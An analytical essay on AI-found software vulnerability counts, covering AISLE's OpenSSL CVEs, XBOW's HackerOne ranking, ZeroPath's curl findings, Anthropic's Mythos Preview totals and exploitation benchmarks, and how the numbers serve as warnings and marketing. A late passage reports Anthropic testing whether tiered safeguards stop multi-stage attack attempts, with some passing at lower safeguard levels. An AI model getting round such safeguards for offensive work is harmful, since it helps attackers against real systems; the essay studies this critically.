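In *OpenSSL Vulnerabilities Cause Risk of Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026), AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, calls finding every new CVE in a major OpenSSL release "historically unprecedented". Finding every CVE in one release is partly luck, because it depends on who else was searching and which fixes were ready. AISLE had sent eight of the 12 reports in December alone. Its share over a longer period is more convincing. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* quotes AISLE as claiming 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs from 2025.

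AISLE's claim that its analyser is autonomous is harder to check. OpenSSL credits four people by name, and its maintainers could judge the reports without knowing how much of the work those people had done.

### How two companies can count the same flaw

OpenAI listed two OpenSSL flaws, CVE-2025-15467 and CVE-2025-11187, as discoveries of Codex Security. They are also the two most serious of AISLE's 12. OpenAI acknowledged "dual reporting" on two of its CVEs, but AISLE's article doesn't mention any other finders.

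AISLE and another company, Metadust, may well both be telling the truth when they say they discovered CVE-2025-11187, a flaw in OpenSSL. AISLE reported it first, on 11 September 2025, and a Metadust researcher reported it independently on 14 October. The fix came out in late January 2026. For those four and a half months, the flaw was still in the public code and only a small group knew about it, so anyone who searched that part of OpenSSL could have found it without copying AISLE.

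The same could happen with Heron, the invented image library. If one company reports the faulty width calculation in March and another reports it in April, the volunteers will write one fix and publish one CVE. Each company can add that CVE to its total, because saying it found the flaw doesn't mean it found it first or that nobody else would have. But anyone who adds the totals together will count the flaw twice. AISLE's 12 OpenSSL flaws and the 16 in OpenAI's appendix add up to 28, but two are on both lists, so there are only 26 different vulnerabilities.

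Anyone can find the overlap between lists of CVEs by comparing the CVE numbers. They can't do this with a total published without a list, and Anthropic's hashes don't help either. Outsiders know about this overlap only because OpenAI published its examples.

Readers can't confirm OpenAI's account from OpenSSL's advisory. But Metadust's report shows that at least two groups found the same flaw within about a month, which supports Project Zero's and Anthropic's case for disclosure deadlines.

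### XBOW's place on the leaderboard

XBOW's AI agent tests live websites from the outside. In June 2025, it reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws in their systems, often for payment. In August, Waisman (2025) wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the agent had also ranked first in the world for the second quarter and that the company would stop pursuing the ranking.

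HackerOne's US leaderboard ranks participants by reputation. TelecomLive's *AI tool Xbow is one of America's best hackers* cites the company's cofounder Michiel Prins as saying that reputation measures how many vulnerabilities a participant has found and how important each one is. It does not measure how many hours or targets the participant needed. This gives a big advantage to a program that can scan thousands of websites at once, even if a competent person would also have found every flaw it finds. XBOW increased this advantage by building software that scored possible targets and picked those likely to give the best return. Its rank is therefore good evidence that the agent could find many real flaws, but weak evidence that it could match the best human researchers on the hardest ones.

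XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives a breakdown of the nearly 1,060 reports it had submitted:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved by the company | 130 |
| Accepted but not resolved | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative, with no action needed | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or waiting for review | 158 |

These add up to 1,044, so the post doesn't account for a few reports. Of the 886 that had an outcome, companies had accepted 433, or 49%. Most of the duplicates probably described real flaws too, and including them would raise the share to 72%. XBOW attributes many of the informative reports to company rules that exclude certain kinds of flaw, such as those in other firms' software.

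This is a respectable record, and few other companies have published their rejections. But some of the post's claims contradict its own figures. It says that programme owners had confirmed "every submission" as a real security issue, but they had not yet reviewed 158 reports and had marked 209 as informative. It also gives severity ratings for 885 vulnerabilities from the previous 90 days, 296 of them high or critical. Companies had accepted only 433 reports in total, so more than half of those 885 must have been duplicates, informative, not applicable or still under review.

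XBOW says the agent needs no human input. Automatic checks tested each finding before it was submitted. For example, to confirm that an attacker could inject a script into a web page, a check opened the page in a browser to see whether the script ran. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work at XBOW, credits the agent's success to such checks and warns against relying on a language model alone to establish that a flaw exists.

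XBOW's security staff then reviewed every finding, because HackerOne's policy on automated tools required it. People also helped work out which systems the agent was allowed to test, but one company still removed XBOW from its programme for breaking a ban on automatic scanners. The 49% acceptance rate covers only findings that passed the staff review. XBOW does not say how many findings its staff rejected, so the agent's own rate could be much lower.

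Outsiders can see the ranking but not most of the reports behind it, which companies usually keep private. The reported counts also differ. XBOW's post mentions "thousands" of validated vulnerabilities as well as 1,060 submissions, while NYU gives 285. XBOW may have counted many findings that it never submitted.

### ZeroPath's 170 bugs in curl

ZeroPath sells a scanner that uses AI to read source code. In September 2025 Joshua Rogers, who then worked at a cryptocurrency firm and had been comparing such products, ran it on curl and sent the maintainers a list of more than 200 possible problems. He later sent two more lists, of 47 and 158 possible problems. The maintainers did most of the sorting.

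ZeroPath (2025) announced on 21 October that its scanner had produced "170 valid bug reports". The post describes 20 changes that Rogers proposed and about 130 patches that the maintainers wrote from the scanner's output, which add up to about 150. The difference may be due to timing, because fixes were still arriving. In *Retrospective*, Rogers also gave a figure of about 150 and expected about 200 soon afterwards. He attributed 98% of the bugs to ZeroPath and the rest to other tools.

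Stenberg's response, *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), was warm but measured. His team merged about 50 fixes from the first list. Some of the other items were false alarms, and many were problems too minor to bother with or points on which the maintainers disagreed. According to Rogers, Stenberg put the share of false positives at around 20%. If that rate applied to the first list, about 80% of its items were correct and about 25% led to a fix, and a company could truthfully report either figure.

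Stenberg thought the tool found so much partly because it can read all of curl's code at once. Older analysers have to build the program first, and curl has so many possible build configurations that no such tool had examined them all. But he called the new tools "more evolution than revolution". Curl's developers already fixed several hundred bugs in a normal release, so 170 more was a smaller change than it sounded.

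Most of ZeroPath's 170 findings were not vulnerabilities. They included memory leaks, mixed-up variables, a misleading comment and an option in a test program that did nothing. The finding that looked most serious, a buffer overflow in an old login feature, did not get a CVE because the feature was so broken that nobody could reach the flaw. The maintainers removed the feature. ZeroPath's post does not list a CVE for any of the 170 findings.

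ZeroPath's count is nevertheless unusually easy to check, mainly because curl's maintainers marked the fixes with the phrase "Reported in Joshua's sarif data". In *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, Willison found 49 finished changes with a simple search while the work was still going on.

The company later used the figure in a much less careful comparison. *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test* (Walker, 2026) compared nearly 170 fixed issues with the single low-severity flaw from the Mythos Preview scan of curl, although the 170 included bugs of every kind and the Mythos count included only confirmed vulnerabilities. The Mythos report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, and by then curl had already fixed everything it wanted to fix from ZeroPath's lists.

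Rogers has since joined AISLE, where he is credited with finding at least one FFmpeg flaw. He has therefore helped produce results for two competing tools, and his skill in choosing what to scan and report may explain part of both companies' success.

### What a list of CVEs leaves out

AISLE's list is much easier to check than a laboratory's total. A reader can pick ten entries and look up who assigned each CVE and whether the project fixed the flaw. But the reader has to trust the outside firms for any of Anthropic's 6,009 valid findings that are still secret.

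However, AISLE's list omits failures, and the company doesn't publish how many reports it has sent, how many the maintainers rejected or how many still have no reply. Readers therefore can't calculate how much work maintainers did for each CVE. The list also omits useful findings without a CVE. In August 2026 AISLE reported 21 valid findings in FFmpeg, only six of which had become CVEs. XBOW published its rejections but no list of reports.

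The length of the list also depends heavily on which projects AISLE searches. Of the 154 CVEs it added in November, 125 were in FFmpeg, where it had listed at most seven a month over the previous four months. About a fifth of the 125 describe the same kind of mistake in different pieces of code, in which part of FFmpeg outputs leftover memory contents. The CVE Program's rules may well call for separate CVEs here, but Mozilla grouped 316 Firefox bugs into three CVEs. A startup would therefore get a longer list by searching FFmpeg than by searching Firefox, even if the flaws in Firefox were more dangerous.

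Who assigns the CVEs matters for the same reason. In May 2026, the examples in AISLE's *CVE Hub* were CVEs assigned by Red Hat, GitHub and Oracle, which had no obvious reason to inflate AISLE's total. The November list links to a "CNA Disclosure Policy", which suggests that AISLE has become an authorised assigner itself. If so, it has some influence over its headline count. The list doesn't show who assigned the 125 CVEs in FFmpeg.

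Simecek and colleagues acknowledge that the flaws AISLE found may not be typical of what AI systems find, and they point readers to a daily census at the University of California, Berkeley, that covers several companies. Such a census can avoid double-counting a flaw that two companies claim, but it can't include reports that maintainers rejected.

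## How much do the counts say about what the models can do?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it presented the model as a leap beyond earlier ones in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and cited thousands of new flaws as evidence. That conclusion follows from the count only if four other things are true:

- The flaws are real.
- The model found them, rather than the people and tools around it.
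- Earlier models would have missed them.
- The company searched about as hard as it had with earlier models.

Most of the flaws that anyone has checked are real. Outsiders know much less about what earlier models would have found in the same code, and companies have published very little about how much effort it took to find the flaws.

### Real flaws, and who found them

Outside firms judged more than 90% of the Anthropic findings they reviewed to be real. Removing duplicates and correcting inflated ratings can shrink a total a lot, but a model whose reports lead to hundreds of fixes is clearly finding real vulnerabilities. False alarms are therefore not the main weakness in the argument that high counts show what a model can do.

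A good harness also helps with the search, so it is harder to tell how much of the result is due to the model. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) measured the harness's effect in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, using a production codebase whose flaws were still unpublished when they scanned it. They gave four models either a minimal prompt or a detailed one with a map of how the program's functions call each other. They compared how many flaws each model found, giving more weight to serious ones.

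| Model | Change with the detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, a small open model | +86% |
| GLM-5.1, a mid-range open model | +36% |
| Composer-2.5, a strong low-cost model | +20% |
| GPT-5.5, the most capable of the four | +2% |

A company using a small model could therefore nearly double its count by improving the harness. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from the extra help, which suggests that its findings depended mostly on the model. But even the minimal prompt ran inside software that picked out suspicious files and had the model recheck its own findings, so the experiment doesn't show what GPT-5.5 would find alone.

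People's contributions vary too. In Anthropic's own searches, the model probably did most of the finding. The counts from Mozilla and the startups measure how well the whole system works, including the staff who built the tools and chose where to search.

### Would earlier models have missed the flaws?

Anthropic emphasised the age of its best finds, such as the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. A flaw's age shows that people and older tools missed it, but not that a model from six months earlier would have, because that model may never have searched the same code.

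AISLE has argued since April that much weaker models can recognise many of these flaws. In a small early test, its staff gave open models the code containing several flaws that Anthropic and others had showcased, and the models reproduced much of the published analysis. In July, AISLE released HoF-Bench, a larger test of the same idea.

Simecek and colleagues tested whether ten small or inexpensive models could rediscover 95 CVEs that AISLE's system had found in eight projects, including OpenSSL and curl. Each model was given the unpatched code and made four passes. A larger model judged the findings, counting a success only if the finding matched the original flaw's location, cause, attack conditions and effect. The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, rediscovered 65 of the 95, and five others found at least 50.

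The benchmark makes the task much easier in one respect by listing one to seven files for the model to examine, always including the one with the flaw. The listed files have a median total of 911 lines. For Heron, the invented image library, this would be like giving the model the code that reads image headers and asking what is wrong with it.

A scanner can work without this hint by examining every file, but it will raise many more false alarms. Suppose a project has 2,000 files, ten of which contain a flaw. A cheap model finds seven of the ten flaws and also raises a false alarm in one file out of five. Given only the ten flawed files, it reports seven real flaws and about two false ones. If it scans the whole project, it reports the same seven flaws and about 400 false ones. Its recall is 70% in both cases, but only the first list is useful without much further checking.

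HoF-Bench can't measure this difference because every task contains a known flaw. The models reported three to four distinct findings for each CVE they rediscovered, and nobody checked whether the others were real. The ratio would probably be worse on files without a known flaw.

The results also depended heavily on the programming language. In runs where the models also received a generated summary of the code, the median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C, and nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in C. Many of Anthropic's most prominent examples, including those in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD, are in C, so HoF-Bench is least effective as a rebuttal to Anthropic's strongest claims.

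A cheap model also isn't necessarily an earlier one. GPT-5.6 luna belongs to a newer generation than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as Mythos Preview. Some of the CVEs may have been described in the models' training data, since all 95 are public.

AISLE has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a system built around models, and it benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than access to the most powerful model. All of the benchmark's authors worked for AISLE or had ties to it, and its own scanner had already found the flaws used in the benchmark. Simecek and colleagues acknowledge this and have published their data so that others can check their choices. Their results are good evidence that small models can recognise many serious flaws once someone has narrowed the search, but they don't show that such models could have produced Anthropic's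 totals.

Another problem with comparing two models' lists of findings is that a model finds different flaws each time it runs. In HoF-Bench, four passes found about 12 to 20 more CVEs per model than one pass. When Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each model twice on the same code, the two runs shared 35% to 83% of their combined findings, depending on the model. So if a company scans code once with an old model and then once with a new one, the second scan will probably find flaws the first missed, even if the two models are equally good.

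In the same study, 14.3% of the 265 confirmed flaws were each found by just one model, and some cheap models found flaws that more expensive ones missed. A list of flaws that only one model found therefore doesn't prove that model is the best.

### Ten times the findings from the same model

A count can also rise simply because a company searched more code. Suppose that an invented company uses the same model, harness and reviewers in February and June, but scans ten times as much code the second time:

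| | February | June |
|---|---|---|
| Code scanned | 10 million lines | 100 million lines |
| Computing cost | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Confirmed, distinct flaws | 40 | 400 |
| Flaws per million lines | 4 | 4 |
| Cost per flaw | $500 | $500 |

If a company increased its budget between February and June and changed nothing else, it could truthfully announce in June that its AI had found ten times as many vulnerabilities as in February. Many readers would wrongly conclude that the AI had improved.

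Real searches have grown by similar amounts. OpenAI's Codex Security scanned 1.2 million commits in the 30 days before its March post and more than 30 million between then and June. If the number of findings per commit stayed constant, the larger number of commits alone would multiply its total by about 25. The rise from 22 to 271 vulnerabilities found in Firefox came with a new harness as well as a new model.

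A better model can also produce a smaller count. If the invented company fixed its 40 flaws and then searched the same ten million lines with a much better model, it might find only 25 more. Something like this may have happened at curl, where other AI tools had already led to hundreds of fixes.

To rule out extra scanning as the explanation, an announcement would need to give these figures for both the old search and the new one:

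- how much code the company scanned, and how many times
- what the computing cost, and how many hours people spent
- what changed in the harness
- how many distinct flaws reviewers confirmed, and what share of the candidates they had reviewed

With these figures, readers could work out the flaws per million lines and the cost of each flaw, and would see that neither had improved in the example. But these rates can still mislead if the newly scanned projects had more flaws to begin with. The most useful addition would be a direct comparison in which the old and new models search the same sample of code several times with the same harness and budget. If the old model found 40 flaws and the new one found 42, the tenfold increase must have come almost entirely from more scanning. If the new one found 120, it would be a much better model.

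Such a test would be affordable. In the example, one search of the ten-million-line sample costs $20,000, so three searches with each of the two models would cost $120,000. By comparison, Anthropic offered its Glasswing partners up to $100 million in usage credits.

### Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examines the public evidence, treating finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. It reaches a much more confident conclusion about exploitation than about finding flaws.

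For exploitation, Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen cybersecurity tests into an index and plotted each model's score by date. The scores had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received was about seven months ahead of that line, reaching in April a score the trend predicted for November. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The two intervals overlap, so the evidence that Mythos Preview beat the trend is stronger than the evidence that it beat GPT-5.5.

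Some people saw little difference between the two models. Epoch AI explains that some of the tests they relied on used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others were so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

Epoch AI could not do the same for finding flaws, because the best models already scored close to the maximum on every test of that skill it knew of. It looked at published vulnerabilities instead. The number of serious ones at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had given its partners the credits along with the model, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found the same flaws with the same budget. Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms has the same problem, because the firms with access to Mythos Preview also received the credits.

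The closest to a direct comparison is Anthropic's own test based on OSS-Fuzz projects, in which a model must find a flaw and then exploit it as far as it can. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview caused at least a crash in 76.7% of attempts, compared with 61.5% for the general-purpose model Opus 4.8 and 80% for the later Mythos 5. Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.8 is real, but much smaller than the growth in Anthropic's headline counts might suggest.

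Epoch AI also took the single flaw from the May scan of curl as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could find there. This now looks doubtful because people found many more vulnerabilities in curl over the next six months.

The review concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. This would be valuable, since people spend so much time checking reports. Garrity found that maintainers rated many flaws as less severe than Claude did, but the review's conclusion could still hold, because earlier models may have exaggerated severity even more.

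### What controlled tests measure

Four kinds of test help to explain why Epoch AI was more confident about exploitation. The table gives recent scores for each.

| Test | What the model gets | What it has to do | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber ranges | Access to a small simulated company network without active defences | Carry out a long series of attack steps | Mythos Preview finished one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10 |
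| CyberGym | A description of one of 1,507 old flaws | Trigger a crash that the patched version doesn't have | GPT-5.5-Cyber 85.6%, Mythos 5 83.8%, GPT-5.5 81.8% |
| ExploitBench | One of 41 old flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with its patch | Get as far as possible towards running its own code | GPT-6 Astra 100% |
| ExploitGym | One of 898 old flaws, with an input that triggers it | Run code without permission | GPT-6 Astra 42.4%, Fable 5.1 30.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%, Opus 5 22.0% |

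The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the cyber ranges. No model had completed the harder one before Mythos Preview. The CyberGym scores, from June, come from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The ExploitGym scores come from a September comparison in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

These tests record failures, which a count leaves out. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws within two hours each, and that Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Both models had the same tasks and time limit, so this is much better evidence of improvement between models than any of Anthropic's totals. The ExploitGym team told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of the flaws can be used to run code, so even a perfect model would score well below 100%.

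Tests can also show how far a model gets with each flaw. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) divide an attack on V8 into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. The public models they tested in May could often make V8 crash but rarely got much further. Of these, only GPT-5.5 completed the last step, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's own coding software. Mythos Preview completed it on 18 of the 41 flaws. A headline count doesn't show this difference, because it includes each flaw once whether the model only noticed it or used it to take over the program.

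Even in a controlled test, equal effort is hard to define. Lee and Brumley point out that ExploitGym's two-hour limit allowed some models about eight times as many steps as others, partly because some companies' services respond faster. They instead gave every model 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool.

A model may score well on these benchmarks because the answers were in its training data. Counts of new flaws mostly avoid this problem, because a model can't learn from a description that nobody has published. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in September, OpenAI suspected that some of the material had been in its training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement set of 20 V8 flaws that became public between June and August. According to noze, Astra scored 39.0% on these and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%. Training data may not explain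 the whole drop from 100%, because the newer flaws could be harder or the scoring stricter. In a separate test of coding agents, Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports removing 63 solutions because the model had recalled the real fix.

CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym all give the model information about the flaw at the start, so they don't measure whether it could have found the flaw itself. Astra found and used two unknown flaws while working on OpenAI's newer set, but that was not the task. A model's skill at exploiting flaws is not a reliable guide to its skill at finding them. SecurityWeek reports that on Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them. Anthropic says this is because it did not train Opus 5 directly for offensive work.

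### How researchers weigh counts against benchmarks

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, November 2026), a survey, rates AI systems on how independently they find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities, and on how often their results are correct. It gives more weight to results on real software than to benchmark scores, which it treats as supporting evidence because success on prepared tasks doesn't establish what a system has done on real software or how much people helped.

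They don't accept companies' counts without question either, and grade each claim by whether it comes from the developer alone, includes details that others can check, or has independent confirmation. They measure correctness as the share of a system's reported results that prove right, because nobody knows how many flaws the system missed. A company can establish a rating with this share alone if it covers hundreds of results, but a small sample needs other evidence.

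By these standards, AI agents could find vulnerabilities without human help by about June 2025 and were as accurate as experts by August 2025, eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to the survey, Mythos Preview extended that accuracy to code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. The survey's main evidence is the 90.6% true positive rate from Anthropic's open-source scan. Some projects in that scan had probably received much less scrutiny than others, so the rate is weaker evidence of accuracy on heavily examined code.

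The rating also depends on who decides which reports are correct. The curl maintainers accepted only 11% of OSS Scanner's 45 reports as vulnerabilities, which would fall below the survey's minimum standard, but 45 reports to one project are too few to rate a system.

The survey used AI agents to search more than 50,000 sources and propose ratings. When two authors first scored 16 recent cases, they agreed with the agents on the level of independence in only ten. After the authors explained their rules more fully and the agents tried again, the authors and agents agreed on 15. The broad history is probably right, but the exact dates are less certain.

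The headline count has almost no effect on these ratings. A system that reports 1,000 flaws and is right about 900 has the same accuracy as one that reports 10,000 and is right about 9,000. This avoids rewarding a company for scanning more code, but it also means the survey doesn't show when a model finds far more flaws for the same effort. Lbath and colleagues advise anyone who reports flaws found with AI to publish how many targets they searched and how many reports they sent. Readers could then at least tell when a larger total came from searching more projects.

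## How did the counts serve as warnings and as marketing?

In February 2026, Anthropic launched a security product and cited more than 500 flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6 as evidence that the product would work. In April, it cited thousands of flaws found by Mythos Preview as a reason not to release that model publicly. A large count can support either decision, because a tool that finds flaws helps both people who fix them and people who exploit them. It is less clear how much the counts influenced the decisions. Several of the numbers also changed as other people repeated them.

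### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. It warned that other developers would soon have similar models, that some of them might not handle these models safely, and that the resulting damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Anthropic therefore gave the model to about 50 organisations first, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

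The warning doesn't depend much on the exact number. An attacker needs only one usable flaw in the software a target runs, so the danger would be almost as great if Mythos Preview had found 500 serious flaws instead of several thousand. The model's ability to turn a flaw into a working attack matters more. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, but said they were worse than Mythos Preview at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them.

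The evidence for that difference came from a controlled test in which Anthropic gave its models five attempts to exploit each of 50 known flaws in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Mythos Preview ran its own code in 181 of the 250 attempts and Opus 4.6 in two. Unlike the two headline counts, this result gives a reason to sell one model and withhold the other.

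flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objects that this was not a test of Firefox, because Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox and other defences, and that Mythos Preview had not found the flaws itself. Both points are correct. The test therefore doesn't show that the model could break into an ordinary user's browser, but the two models faced the same conditions, so the comparison between them still holds.

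Anthropic had also drafted its warning before it announced the count. In March, it accidentally made public a draft blog post about Mythos. In passages quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would outpace defenders. Those passages do not mention a number of flaws, but the news still rattled the cybersecurity industry, including investors in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler.

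The counts probably did more to persuade other people. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeated the partners' count of 10,000 serious flaws before announcing access for about 150 more organisations. CyberScoop reported at the time that governments and financial institutions were reviewing the risks of a model that had found thousands of flaws, but it did not say whether the number had prompted the reviews.

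At least one official body repeated a count as fact. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), gave the total three days after Anthropic published it. The notice also said that researchers had identified 6,202 high or critical flaws in open-source projects, but that number was the model's estimate, and reviewers had confirmed only 1,094 flaws at those levels.

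Anthropic, which had been discussing the model with US officials, also wrote that such abilities were another reason for the US and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". Many people with no stake in Anthropic hold that view, but policies based on it would also tend to help American AI companies such as Anthropic.

### OpenAI and Google warned without a count

OpenAI issued a similar warning four months before Glasswing, based on a different kind of evidence. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) cited results from capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as if each new model might be able to develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems or give real help with complex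 intrusions. It also announced tiered access, which would give approved defenders more capable versions of its models.

A score like this works better as a warning than a total does, because it also reflects failures. But it may still be weak evidence about attacks on real networks, where defenders can respond. OpenAI also used the post partly as an advertisement, inviting applications for Aardvark, which it said had found "novel CVEs", though it didn't say how many.

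Google made a milder version of the argument when it announced CodeMender in October 2025. Popa and Flynn wrote that as AI found more flaws, people alone would find it harder to keep up. In July 2026, when Google offered CodeMender to its cloud customers, Gerstenhaber and Viernickel told security teams to "fight AI with AI". They also announced a version that runs on a specialised model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, and is available only to a small group of governments and trusted partners. They gave no count of flaws to justify either the product or the restriction.

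### 129,000 flaws and three levels of access

Anthropic's largest count came with a decision to widen access. On 6 October 2026, it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security professionals models with fewer safeguards. The merged programme has three levels. The first covers defensive work such as responding to break-ins, the second adds authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, and the third, with the fewest safeguards, is for organisations that test systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the third level.

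According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic said Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 "verified" vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own open-source scanning had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Anthropic expected the true impact to be "at least five times higher", because only some partners had answered its survey.

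For the open-source flaws, "verified" probably means what Anthropic labels "valid" on its dashboard. Two days later, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed about 6,000 candidates from open-source projects, and 5,500 is about 92% of that, close to the dashboard's true positive rate. If "verified" does mean "valid", the 5,500 include duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The partners' meaning is less clear. They may have used different standards, and their totals may overlap.

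Multiplying by five would raise the total from 129,000 to about 645,000, or the serious flaws from 33,000 to about 165,000, but it would also make the uncertainty much larger. It assumes that the partners who didn't answer found about as many flaws as those who did. They may have found fewer, because the roughly 150 organisations that joined in June had at most two months with the model by the end of July, while the first partners had four. Partners with impressive results may also have been more willing to answer.

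Outsiders can check hardly any of this. Mosk estimated about 2,800 extra published flaws in six months for 13 of the organisations with access. Todd writes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

The count did not show whether the new programme's safeguards would separate the levels, which was the main safety question. Anthropic tested this with 50 attempts at multi-stage attacks. The safeguards stopped every attempt by an ordinary user at the first prompt. They blocked 46 of the 50 at the first level and none at the second, where the model completed 34, the same number as without safeguards. Anthropic said these results gave it confidence that it could widen access safely, but they don't show how well the company can tell trustworthy applicants from dishonest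 ones.

### Counts and product launches

Most of the counts appeared in or shortly before an announcement of something the company sold or planned to sell.

| Date | Count | Product or offer |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 72 fixes (Google) | CodeMender for cloud customers, nine months later |
| 5 February 2026 | More than 500 serious flaws (Anthropic) | Claude Code Security, 15 days later |
| 6 March 2026 | 10,561 high-severity findings (OpenAI) | Codex Security, in the same post, free for a month |
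| 7 April 2026 | Thousands of zero-days (Anthropic) | Mythos Preview for selected organisations, with free credits at first |
| 22 May 2026 | More than ten thousand serious flaws (Anthropic) | Claude Security, promoted in the same post |
| 6 October 2026 | 129,000 flaws (Anthropic) | Three levels of access to its models |
| 8 October 2026 | 29,000 candidates (Anthropic) | OSS Scanner, free for open-source projects |

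A research result can change when it becomes a selling point, as it did in Anthropic's February launch of Claude Code Security. Anthropic's researchers had written that some of the 500 flaws had gone undetected for decades. *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), which introduced the product, omitted the word "some" and described over 500 vulnerabilities as "bugs that had gone undetected for decades", so the claim now seemed to apply to all of them.

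The count was also weak evidence for the product's main selling point. Anthropic said that Claude Code Security would catch flaws in business logic and access control, which older scanners often miss. But the search that found the 500 vulnerabilities had concentrated on memory corruption, so customers with web applications could learn little from the count about how well the tool would work for them.

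Some buyers were likely to take the count of 500 flaws seriously anyway. VentureBeat told security directors to expect questions from their boards and called the flaws a "standing budget justification" for rethinking how they pay for code security. It also asked Anthropic for the false positive rate and the number of patches, but the lead researcher was unavailable and the article gives neither figure.

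Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* records that shares in JFrog, which sells tools for managing software components, fell by almost 25% on the day of the launch, and CrowdStrike's fell by 7%. Forrester thought investors had overreacted in CrowdStrike's case, since that company doesn't analyse code. It also thought the number and quality of the flaws mattered less than the scanner's inclusion in a product customers already paid for. In its view, Anthropic's main aim was to get companies to trust the code Claude writes, so that they would use Claude more, rather than to take over the market for security tools.

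OpenAI included its vulnerability count of 10,561 in the announcement of Codex Security, along with praise from the network equipment maker NETGEAR. The free month of Codex Security was probably more useful to a potential customer than the count. OpenAI had not published how many of the agent's findings were wrong, but a company could check this by trying the agent on its own code.

Glasswing also combined help for defenders with a commercial offer. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source organisations. The credits paid for real security work, but they could be spent only on Anthropic's own model and cost the company less than their face value if it normally makes a profit on usage. By the time the credits ran out, many participants would have built their security work around the model, and continued use would cost $25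 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to it and $125 per million it produced.

In May, the Glasswing progress report gave readers security advice that may well have been good but also advertised an Anthropic product. Most readers could not use the model that had helped find ten thousand flaws. Anthropic warned them that similar models would soon be widespread, and told them to strengthen their defences now, adding that publicly available models could help. It then recommended Claude Security, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and reported that customers had used that model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

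CodeMender's launch on Google Cloud is the exception. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel did not repeat the figure of 72 fixes or give a newer total. They quoted three customers, none of whom gave a number. One was an engineer at Palo Alto Networks, which was also one of Anthropic's launch partners.

### How the numbers changed in retelling

Many people saw these counts only in news reports, which sometimes changed the description of what had been counted. OpenAI wrote that the 10,561 findings came from repositories "in our beta cohort" and described its reports to open-source projects separately. The Hacker News combined the two, writing that the findings "include vulnerabilities in various open-source projects" such as OpenSSH, PHP and Chromium. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits* placed all of the findings in major open-source projects.

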